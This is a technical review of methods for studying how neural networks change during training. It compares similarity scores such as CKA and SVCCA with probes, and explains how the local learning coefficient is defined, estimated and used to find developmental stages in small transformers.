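Ding and colleagues found that similarity scores track probe accuracy well when the differences are large. They compared each of the 12 layers in ten BERT models, trained from different seeds, with the layer that had the highest probe accuracy on sentiment. The rank correlation between distance and the drop in probe accuracy was 0.905 for CKA and 0.829 for PWCCA. When the representations differed in seed and in how many components were missing, PWCCA had the higher correlation, at 0.870 compared with 0.751 for CKA.

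PWCCA can be too sensitive. It scored the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA more plausibly scored the seventh layer as closer to its counterpart in the other model than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own.

It is also easy to make the score collapse while most information survives. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a test on artificial data whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, as it often is in real layers. Deleting only the strongest direction lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273, and debiasing made almost no difference. A probe could still read any property encoded in the remaining directions. Lampinen and colleagues saw this in a trained network, where removing the top directions damaged the hard property less than the easy one.

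### Probes and SVCCA on the same language model

Saphra and Lopez compared probes and SVCCA. They trained a two-layer LSTM language model for 50 epochs on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia and examined it after each epoch. Their probes were small nonlinear classifiers that predicted the tag of the current word or the next one. Probe accuracy stayed nearly flat, even though the model's loss was falling and its layers were still changing.

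To use SVCCA, Saphra and Lopez trained separate LSTM networks called taggers. A tagger reads text as the language model does, but it predicts a label for the next word instead of the word itself. Some taggers predicted parts of speech and others semantic categories. The topic tagger predicted which of 100 Wikipedia articles the text came from. After each epoch of the language model's training, they compared each of its layers with the corresponding layer of each fully trained tagger. They reasoned that a model that encodes parts of speech should resemble a network trained to predict them.

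They needed reference points to interpret the scores. For an upper limit, they compared the model with a second language model trained on the same data from different initial weights. The similarity between the two rose during training to about 0.64, so they did not expect any tagger to score higher. For a lower limit, they compared the model with taggers trained on randomly shuffled labels. Those scores were well above zero, probably because the structure of the text shapes a network's activations even when the labels are random.

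In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and less similar to the semantic taggers. Similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilise. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns parts of speech early and keeps learning about topic later in training, perhaps as it gets better at remembering words from further back.

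The embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, showed the opposite trend, starting fairly similar to the taggers' embedding layers and becoming less similar during training. The first recurrent layer also became less similar to every tagger at first, then more similar. Saphra and Lopez suggest that networks trained on text first learn simple properties of words that are useful for almost any task, then replace them with more specialised ones.

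The SVCCA comparison took hours, while refitting the probes took days. Each tagger needed training only once, and its activations could then be reused for every epoch of the language model.

### Are probes ineffective for studying training?

Saphra and Lopez concluded from the flat curves that probes are ineffective for understanding learning dynamics. But the comparison favours SVCCA less than it seems to, and later studies did detect learning with probes.

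The taggers also needed labels, and Saphra and Lopez trained them on between 665,000 and 943,000 labelled tokens. The comparison could run on unlabelled text, which is an advantage, but someone still had to choose the properties in advance. SVCCA needs no labels when it compares two checkpoints, but it does when used this way.

Similarity to a tagger is also an indirect test of whether a property is decodable. The score covers all the directions that SVCCA keeps, and a tagger's layer encodes much besides the tags, such as word identity. A language model could therefore encode a tag perfectly in one weak direction and still have a low score. Saphra and Lopez's language model was consistently less similar to the real topic tagger than to one trained on shuffled topics. They take this to mean that the model discarded topic information early in training. A more cautious reading is that the layers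 were organised differently, which leaves open how well a probe could have decoded the topic.

The probes' accuracy may have stayed flat because they could memorise the usual tag of each word, a problem that Saphra and Lopez raise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran into it in *Probing Across Time*, which studied RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. In a pilot study, their nonlinear probes did very well even on the untrained model, in some cases almost as well as on any checkpoint, so the probes could not show what the model learned. Liu and colleagues switched to linear probes and applied them to about 62 checkpoints. On linguistic tasks, 97% of the total improvement in the linear probes' average accuracy came in the first 20% of training.

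Timing is another likely reason. Saphra and Lopez took their first measurement after a full epoch, when the model had already processed 227 million tokens. Most of the rise may be over by then, according to *Subspace Chronicles* by Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023). They studied MultiBERTs, which are BERT models trained from different seeds. Probe scores for many tasks were already close to their final values at step 20,000, the earliest public checkpoint after initialisation, so the researchers retrained the first part of five runs and saved 29 more checkpoints.

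They used these to train 2,610 linear probes covering nine tasks. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The part-of-speech and topic probes both passed 90% of their final scores by around step 10,000, or 133 million tokens. An LSTM may learn at a different speed from BERT, but these figures make it plausible that Saphra and Lopez started measuring too late to see the rise.

Other probe studies, including the one on AlphaZero, also found change. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) studied ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and found that probe accuracy on parts of speech rose quickly during the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. Accuracy on semantic roles, which record who did what to whom, peaked around step 150,000 and then declined slightly. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) reports that probe performance on RoBERTa peaked early for syntactic tasks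 but kept improving for semantic ones.

These results agree with part of the order that Saphra and Lopez found, in which parts of speech settle before more complex properties. They give less support to the finding that topic arrives late, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues saw topic and parts of speech level off at about the same time. However, the two studies defined topic differently, one using Wikipedia articles and the other using online discussion groups.

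Saphra and Lopez were right that accuracy can stay flat while the representation changes, but probes can detect this change too if researchers measure more than accuracy. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured description length. For parts of speech, it kept falling after the probe's score had levelled off, so the information was still becoming easier to extract.

They also compared the directions that successive probes used. The weights of a probe for several classes span a subspace of the activations. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are matrices of perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, the angles between the subspaces are

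$$\theta_i=\arccos\sigma_i(Q_1^\top Q_2)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$th singular value. An angle of 0 degrees means that the two probes share a direction, and 90 degrees means that the directions are perpendicular. From one checkpoint to the next, the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees during the steep rise in scores, and by 5 to 20 degrees near the end of training. Between models from different seeds, the angle was always above 80 degrees. The layers where the probes found the most information were nevertheless similar across seeds.

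Like a similarity score, these angles measure how far a representation has moved, but only in the directions that matter for a chosen property. In the invented example, a probe for $s$ would use the second neuron at both B and C, so the angle would be 0, indicating no change, even though a CKA of almost 0 indicates that the representations are very different. Measuring the angles still requires labels, and random variation in probe training can make the angles larger.

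The conclusion that probes are ineffective for studying training therefore applies only to probes that can memorise their labels and to measurements that begin after most of the learning is over.

### The same readouts from a different organisation

Two networks' readouts could agree perfectly even if the networks organised their neurons differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* by training small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a loss term that pushed neurons with the same preferred digit to respond alike. The neurons in these networks split into groups of specialists, while those in the ordinary networks mostly responded to several digits to varying degrees.

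Ordinary and specialised networks both classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. Their average CKA similarity to ordinary networks was also the same, at 0.976, so CKA did not distinguish them. Bertram and colleagues then used Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, which treats each neuron as a point whose position depends on its responses to the inputs, and measures how well the distances between neurons in one network can be matched with those in another. On this measure, ordinary networks scored 0.958 and specialised ones 0.502.

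CKA does not change when a layer's activations are rotated, so it does not register changes in individual neurons that amount to a rotation. Such a rotation can turn a layer in which each neuron responds to one digit into one in which every neuron responds to a mixture of digits. A refit probe's accuracy would not reveal this change either, unless the probe's penalty favours using few neurons.

Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work, including that of Harvey and colleagues, had already established how closely these scores are tied to linear readouts. They add an experiment that deliberately changes the organisation while keeping the scores level. The organisation also seemed to affect how accurate the networks were on unfamiliar input. On heavily blurred digits, the specialised networks averaged 28.2% accuracy, against 31.8% for the ordinary ones. This evidence is weaker because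 the differences at individual levels of heavy blur were not statistically significant.

The experiment used one shallow architecture and one extra loss term, which also made individual neurons more selective. No one has tested whether ordinary training produces such reorganisations between checkpoints while CKA stays level. CKA did begin to fall, to 0.936, when the extra term was stronger, so it is not completely insensitive to such changes.

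## How the local learning coefficient is defined and estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the set of low-loss weights around a checkpoint shrinks as the definition of "low" becomes stricter.

### Volume near a minimum

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, and its loss exceeds the minimum by $w^2$. The loss is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. If the excess loss is $w^4$ instead, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The LLC is the exponent of $\varepsilon$, so it is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With two weights, the low-loss set has an area instead of a length:

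| Loss above the minimum | Size of the low-loss set | LLC | Shrinkage when $\varepsilon$ falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 100-fold |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free between −1 and 1 | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 10-fold |

In the third row the low-loss set is a disc, which shrinks in both directions. In the last row it is a strip that gets narrower but not shorter, so the free weight adds nothing to the LLC. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes the LLC as a weighted count of constrained directions. A direction adds 1/2 if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the loss rises as a fourth power, and 0 if the direction is unused.

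If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, a network with $d$ weights has an LLC of $d/2$. Degeneracy lowers the LLC. In the earlier example of a network that uses two weights only through their sum, the loss might be $(w_1+w_2)^2$. The low-loss set is then a diagonal strip, and the LLC is 1/2 instead of 1.

### Why counting zero curvatures fails

A common way to look for free directions is to compute the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along perpendicular directions. A zero eigenvalue does not guarantee that the weights can move freely in that direction, because the loss can have zero curvature at the minimum and still rise away from it. For example, the second derivative of $w^4$ is $12w^2$, which is zero at the minimum, just as it is for a flat loss.

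The standard formula for the volume also fails. When the loss has positive curvature in every direction, the volume is proportional to $|\det H|^{-1/2}\varepsilon^{d/2}$, where $H$ is the Hessian. If the curvature is zero in even one direction, the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that a second-order approximation does not contain enough information to predict how the volume shrinks at such a point.

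Counting nonzero curvatures sometimes gives the correct LLC. Ji and colleagues prove that the LLC is half the number of independent ways in which small weight changes alter the network's predictions, provided that this number is the same at all nearby weights. This condition holds when a weight has no effect on the predictions, but it fails when the error in a prediction is $w^2$ and the squared error is therefore $w^4$. The prediction then changes at a rate of $2w$, which is zero at the minimum and nonzero everywhere around it, so the number of independent ways is 0 at the minimum and 1 nearby.

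Curvature also depends on the units of the weights. Writing $v=10w$ turns a loss of $w^2$ into $v^2/100$, and the curvature falls from 2 to 0.02, but the exponent stays at 1/2. ReLU networks allow this kind of rescaling, since dividing one layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables that preserves the loss. They also rescaled two layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their LLC estimates hardly changed, but they had to set each layer's step size by hand for this test.

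### The volume law

Real losses are rarely sums of separate powers. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate weights, gives the general form. Near a minimum $w^*$, the volume of weights with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum approaches

$$V(\varepsilon)= c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. Here $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a positive constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m$ is 1, the logarithm disappears and the law has the same form as the examples in the table.

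The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero wherever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross. When both weights are between −1 and 1, the region with loss at most $\varepsilon$ has an area of $4\varepsilon^{1/2}\bigl(1+\tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$, which gives an LLC of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2 at the centre of the cross.

Watanabe's original coefficient described the global minima of the loss. Researchers rarely have access to these minima, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, so Lau and colleagues restricted the volume to a small ball around a local minimum. A larger ball may include more degenerate minima. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), enlarging the ball can therefore lower the coefficient but never raise it.

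The LLC also describes how the number of bits needed to specify the weights grows with precision. Staying within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes about $\lambda\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, so each halving of the tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits. In this sense, a solution with a lower LLC is simpler.

This kind of simplicity depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1 and computes $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$. The function $f_1$ returns its input, while $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=0$, where the model computes the lookup table, the squared error rises only as $w^{16}$, so the LLC is 1/16. At $w=1$, where the model returns its input, the LLC is 1/2. By this measure, the lookup table is simpler for this model.

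### The free energy formula

The LLC matters in statistics because it helps determine what a Bayesian learner believes. Bayesian learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all the settings of the weights. The training data turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that predict the data well. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of

$$Z_n=\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

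where the integral covers the region, $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_n$ is the average loss on them, and $\varphi$ is the prior. A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability. For a region around $w^*$, Watanabe's formula is

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O_p(1)$$

The last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. The first two terms trade off loss against complexity. A difference in loss is multiplied by the number of examples, $n$, while a difference in the LLC is multiplied only by $\log n$. The posterior can therefore favour a simpler solution with somewhat higher loss when there are few examples, but with enough examples it always favours the solution with lower loss.

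The change can be sudden. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.51 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 30. Ignoring the smaller terms, the difference in free energy is

$$F_A-F_B=0.01\,n-20\ln n$$

This is zero at about 19,800 examples. At 19,200 examples, more than 99% of the two regions' combined probability is in A, and at 20,400, more than 99% is in B. The posterior moves almost entirely from A to B while the data grow by about 6%, even though neither region changes.

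### The sampling estimator

For a large network, nobody can compute the volume or the free energy directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from the loss at randomly sampled weights near the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\bigr),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\ln n}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

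The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps them near the checkpoint. If $n$ is 1,000,000, $n\beta$ is about 72,400. If the checkpoint's loss is 2.000 and the sampled weights have an average loss of 2.010, the estimate is about 724.

The toy losses show why the formula recovers the exponent. For $w^2$, without the second term, sampling from $e^{-n\beta w^2}$ gives an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. For $w^4$, the average loss is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4. A free weight adds nothing to the estimate because it never changes the loss.

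To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from the checkpoint, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{2}\bigl[-n\beta\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\bigr]+\text{noise}$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a small random batch and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$ for each weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the second term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them around. After an initial period called burn-in, the program records the batch losses and averages them.

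SGLD samples only approximately because it uses small batches and doesn't correct its numerical errors. Lau and colleagues tested it on a small ReLU network against a slower method that uses all the data at every step and corrects these errors. The two methods gave similar estimates on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

### Temperature, localisation, step size and chain length

| Setting | What it controls | Signs of a bad choice |
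|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature, $\beta$ | How strongly the samples favour low loss | Estimates change considerably with small changes in $\beta$ |
| Localisation strength, $\gamma$ | How strongly the samples stay near the checkpoint | Too weak: samples drift to lower loss and the estimate turns negative. Too strong: the estimate no longer reflects the loss |
| Step size, $\eta$ | How far the weights move at each step | Too small: the loss is still rising at the end, and the estimate is too low. Too large: the loss spikes, or the estimate is enormous or not a number |
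| Chain length | How long the sampler has to explore | Too short: the loss is still rising at the end, and the estimate is too low |

The value $\beta=1/\ln n$ comes from a theorem of Watanabe's, under which the estimate is correct on average as $n$ goes to infinity. With finite data, the temperature and the localisation strength together determine which directions count. For a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$, the estimate is, as Ji and colleagues show,

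$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma}$$

If $n\beta$ is 1,000 and $\gamma$ is 10, a direction with a curvature of 1 adds 0.495, close to the full 1/2. One with a curvature of 0.01 adds 0.25, and one with a curvature of 0.0001 adds only 0.005, almost the same as a flat direction.

This matters for the attention heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B, where Ji and colleagues found no gap between large curvatures and those that are practically zero. Over part of the range they examined, the number of constrained directions grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$, and it never levelled off. An estimate for such a model therefore has little meaning without its settings, and researchers can compare two checkpoints only if they use the same settings for both.

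Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. To check it, they calculate how often a sampler with error correction would have accepted the proposed steps, aiming for an average between 90% and 95%. They also recommend running the chain until the loss is completely flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean that the coefficient is seriously underestimated. In their tests on image classifiers, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

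Stronger localisation prevents negative estimates, but it can outweigh the gradient. A smaller step size also helps, but it requires a longer chain. For problematic chains, Lau and colleagues advise keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and gradually lowering the step size while lengthening the chain.

Some newer samplers are easier to tune. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD adapts the step size to each weight, much as the Adam optimiser does in training. Hitchcock and Hoogland tried it on the attention heads of a four-layer transformer, where it gave consistent estimates over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. When the step size was much too large, it returned NaN (not a number) values, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

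### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the population loss, the average over all possible data. A checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one, because training is still lowering the loss. If the sampler reaches nearby points with lower loss, the estimate can be negative, even though the true LLC never is.

Lau and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem. In networks whose true coefficient they knew, estimates at the points where gradient descent ended were about as accurate as estimates at exact minima. This supports using the method at the end of training, but provides little evidence about its accuracy at checkpoints where the loss is still falling quickly.

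Ji and colleagues encountered a severe form of this problem in Pythia-1B. They measured the loss on a narrow task, predicting closing brackets, for several components and for the full model at four checkpoints. With the standard settings of a widely used library, the estimates were negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases. At the smaller of two step sizes, the typical weight moved by about three times its usual size, and the sampler in effect fine-tuned the model on brackets. The predictions stayed intact when the localisation strength $\gamma$ was around 700,000, but the gradient then had practically no influence.

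They avoided the problem by replacing the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. The estimate then measures something slightly different, which is how far the weights can move without changing the predictions. A change that improved the predictions would count as a departure, just like one that made them worse.

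Lau and colleagues note that some technical conditions of the theory may not hold for real data. They also approximate the ball around the checkpoint with a gradual pull toward it. They conjecture that this gives the same coefficient when $\gamma$ is suitable, but have not proved it.

### Gradient descent and Bayesian inference

The free energy formula describes Bayesian learning, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls the best understood way for such models to learn. Networks learn by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible weight settings instead of weighing them all at once. The Bayesian transitions also happen as the number of examples grows, whereas checkpoints differ in the number of training steps.

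This objection affects predictions about training more than the measurement. The volume of low-loss weights around a checkpoint is a property of the loss, however the network got there, and the sampler only explores that volume afterwards. But the claim that training should jump from a simple solution to a more complex and accurate one requires gradient descent to behave somewhat like a Bayesian learner. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that theory establishes the LLC's role in favouring some solutions over others only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it also applies to gradient descent.

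Part of their evidence comes from training ResNet-18 to classify small photographs, with five seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished them. In another experiment, they trained a network with 1.9 million weights on handwritten digits, using either ordinary stochastic gradient descent or entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to minimise a local free energy. As they expected, entropy-SGD found solutions with lower estimated LLCs. The estimates for both optimisers were around 1,000, far below the maximum of about 930,000.

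These experiments show that the choice of optimiser affects the LLC in the expected direction. They don't show that gradient descent minimises the free energy or that it changes solutions when the formula predicts it will. Studies that use the LLC to divide transformer training into stages are more relevant to when solutions change, but they too can find changes in the curve without showing that Bayesian learning explains them.

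### Accuracy where the true value is known

For most networks, the true LLC is unknown. The main exceptions are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear step in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but a deep linear network is highly degenerate. Even in the smallest case, $y=abx$, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks.

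Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC for hundreds of random deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely followed the theoretical values over the whole range. However, those values came from Aoyagi's formula, which gives the smallest LLC among all the optimal weight settings, while Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC at randomly chosen optimal settings. As Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, the theoretical value was therefore only a lower bound on the true LLC at those settings.

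Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore constructed weight settings whose exact LLC they could calculate, and compared five samplers. At the most degenerate weight settings in networks with around 10 million weights, every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs broke down. The two samplers that adapt their steps to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They were also better at ranking networks by their true LLC, which matters more than absolute accuracy for following a network through training.

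The errors also depended on the degeneracy. In networks with up to about 10,000 weights, plain SGLD was accurate at typical optimal settings but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at the typical settings. If a network becomes more degenerate during training, part of the change in its estimated LLC could therefore come from the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland also chose the step size that gave the most accurate results on average, which is impossible when the true value is unknown.

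Deep linear networks don't show every kind of degeneracy either. Their LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. For $w^4$, one direction leads away from the minimum, but the LLC is 1/4 instead of 1/2. The benchmark therefore doesn't test losses like $w^4$, where the LLC differs most clearly from a count of directions.

There is also no theory explaining why the samplers work. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption, so the accuracy of the estimates has only been shown empirically.

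### Estimates for billion-parameter models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the preconditioned sampler and checked the results against a property they could measure independently. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and looked for the smallest number that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. The volume law predicts a connection, because a model with a low LLC has more low-loss weights around it and should tolerate coarser rounding. For small tolerances, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

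$$b\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

Urdshals and colleagues found that models with higher estimated LLCs needed finer rounding. The relationship was linear over a large part of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. However, they left some checkpoints out of the fits, and some correlation was likely because both quantities rose during training. The result supports the LLC estimates' ordering of the checkpoints more than their absolute values. Urdshals and colleagues name sensitivity to the settings and a likely gap between the estimated and true values as the main limitations.

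Ji and colleagues report that by 2026 researchers had applied the LLC and related methods to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores other models' answers during training.

Besides using the KL divergence, Ji and colleagues kept only samples from a region where Pythia-1B's predictions on the bracket task barely changed. The loss in this region was almost exactly quadratic. Higher powers, such as $w^4$, typically contributed about 0.03% of the estimate, so it was almost entirely a count of curved directions. The subtler degeneracy that motivates the LLC may matter only at tolerances or distances that these samples did not reach. Ji and colleagues also tested only one model on one artificial task, and varied the weights of only one attention head or MLP at a time. Changing all the weights together could reveal degeneracy that these measurements missed.

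## Developmental stages found with the local learning coefficient

Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint produces a curve over training. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the plateaus of this curve, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling. They based this on the free energy formula, which predicts that a Bayesian learner will change suddenly from one solution to another. They expected a large network to change more gradually but still pause between changes.

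They studied two small transformers. The language model has about 3 million parameters, arranged in two layers of eight attention heads with no MLPs, and trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. The regression model has about 50,000 parameters and does have MLPs. For each model, they found the stage boundaries in three steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, using the same sequence of random noise every time so that the curve is less jagged.
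2. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates.
3. Compute the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step, and mark the points where the slope is zero or dips close to it.

The logarithm compensates for the LLC changing more slowly as training goes on. The boundaries depend on this choice, the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero counts as a plateau. Once these are fixed, a program can find the stages without further human judgement.

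### Five stages in a language model

The first column of this table comes from the LLC curve, and Hoogland and colleagues filled in the rest with measurements they designed for language models.

| Steps | What changed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which | Predictions came close to the pair frequencies in the training data |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use word order | Loss fell on common sequences, and removing position information began to hurt |
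| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form | Two first-layer heads attended more to the preceding token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed | Two second-layer heads began to look back to earlier occurrences of the current token |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | |

A bigram is a pair of consecutive tokens. To test whether the model had learned bigrams, the researchers counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, then measured the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions. The cross-entropy reached its minimum around step 900, only 0.3 above the lowest possible value.

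The model's positional embeddings are learned vectors that encode each token's position in the text. Setting them to zero made almost no difference before step 900 and raised the loss afterwards. The model also became much better at finishing common sequences of three or four tokens, such as "Linux", which its tokeniser splits into "L", "in" and "ux". To rule out a general improvement in using context, Hoogland and colleagues compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with the loss at the same position in ordinary text.

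In the next two stages, the model developed a circuit for repeating sequences from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions the name "Dursley", which consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just read a second "D". The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "urs" now carries the information that "D" came before it.
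2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "D" looks for a position whose preceding token was "D". It finds "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

The circuit doesn't rely on the name having been learned during training, so it works on sequences that never occurred there. This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information from its input without changing its weights.

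Hoogland and colleagues tracked the two kinds of head on random sequences of tokens, where the model could not rely on familiar phrases. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the preceding token during both the third and fourth stages. In the fourth stage, two second-layer heads began to attend from a repeated token back to its earlier occurrence. At the same time, the loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to the loss on the 50th, so the model was benefiting more from the additional context.

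The circuit started to work in the third and fourth stages, but it began to form up to several thousand steps earlier. Near the start of the second stage, the weights of the future induction heads began to line up with the output of first-layer heads, before attention or predictions measurably changed.

### A model that learns regression from its input

The regression model receives a series of examples, each consisting of four random numbers $x$ and a result $y$. Within one series, the same hidden vector $t$ connects them:

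$$y = t\cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The model has to predict each $y$ from the examples before it. Every series has a new hidden vector, so the model cannot memorise the answers.

In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict roughly 0 for every input. This is the best guess for a model that ignores the earlier examples, because the hidden vectors average to zero. The mean squared prediction fell to 0.1, below the noise variance of 0.125. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, the model learned to infer the hidden vector from the examples.

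Smaller changes occurred within this long second stage. The model first improved on early examples in a series while temporarily getting worse on later ones. Around step 23,000, it stopped gaining more from the later examples but continued to improve on the early ones. None of these changes produced a plateau in the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to be large enough to create separate stages.

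### Stages in which the LLC falls

From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the regression model's loss still fell slightly, but its LLC fell too, meaning the network became simpler by that measure. Hoogland and colleagues divide this period into two stages at step 126,000 and attribute part of the LLC's fall to changes in the model's layer normalisation.

A layer normalisation module rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. It then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. During the third stage, a large share of the weights in the last of these modules went to zero, and the model's predictions came to depend on only a handful of dimensions. In the fourth stage, weights in earlier modules also went to zero.

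If a dimension's weight and bias are both zero, the next matrix receives only zeros from it, so the matrix entries that multiply this dimension can take any value. If this happens to three dimensions and ten entries multiply each of them, 30 weights become free. Each free weight lowers the LLC by up to 1/2, so the LLC could fall by as much as 15. Other parts of the model also became simpler. The input embedding nearly lost one of its five dimensions, and several attention heads began attending to fixed positions regardless of the input.

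The model was trained without weight decay or dropout, two common ways of pushing a network towards simpler solutions, so the collapse must come from some tendency of the optimiser or the architecture. The collapse also made the model worse on inputs much larger than usual, even as it kept improving on typical ones. A lower LLC therefore doesn't guarantee that a model performs better on unfamiliar data.

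This explanation requires weights to reach exactly zero, but trained weights only come close, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know whether the collapse accounts for the whole fall. The free energy formula also does not explain why the fall comes late in training. Given two solutions with equal loss, an ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler one all along.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the first version of the paper, suggests that, in general, a rising LLC indicates that the model is forming new structure and a falling LLC indicates that it is compressing what it has. This rule fits the regression model well but the language model less well. The language model's LLC fell during the third stage, just as the previous-token heads were forming, and the post calls this fall mysterious.

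A one-layer language model finished learning bigrams, began to use positions and started to improve on longer sequences at step 900, exactly as in the two-layer model. But its LLC had been falling since step 400, and Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why. These two cases show that the direction of the LLC can be misleading, although it gives some indication of what a network is doing.

### Comparison with curvature

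If the Hessian showed the same stages, there would be little reason to estimate the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues therefore computed the trace of the regression model's Hessian (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) and its largest single curvature.

These statistics missed three of the four stage boundaries. They rose with the LLC at the beginning of the second stage, but around step 20,000 they began to fall while the LLC kept rising. Both fell early in the third stage, and then the curvature began to rise again around step 120,000. Both statistics depend mainly on the few directions with the largest curvature, whereas the LLC also depends on the many directions in which the loss rises gently.

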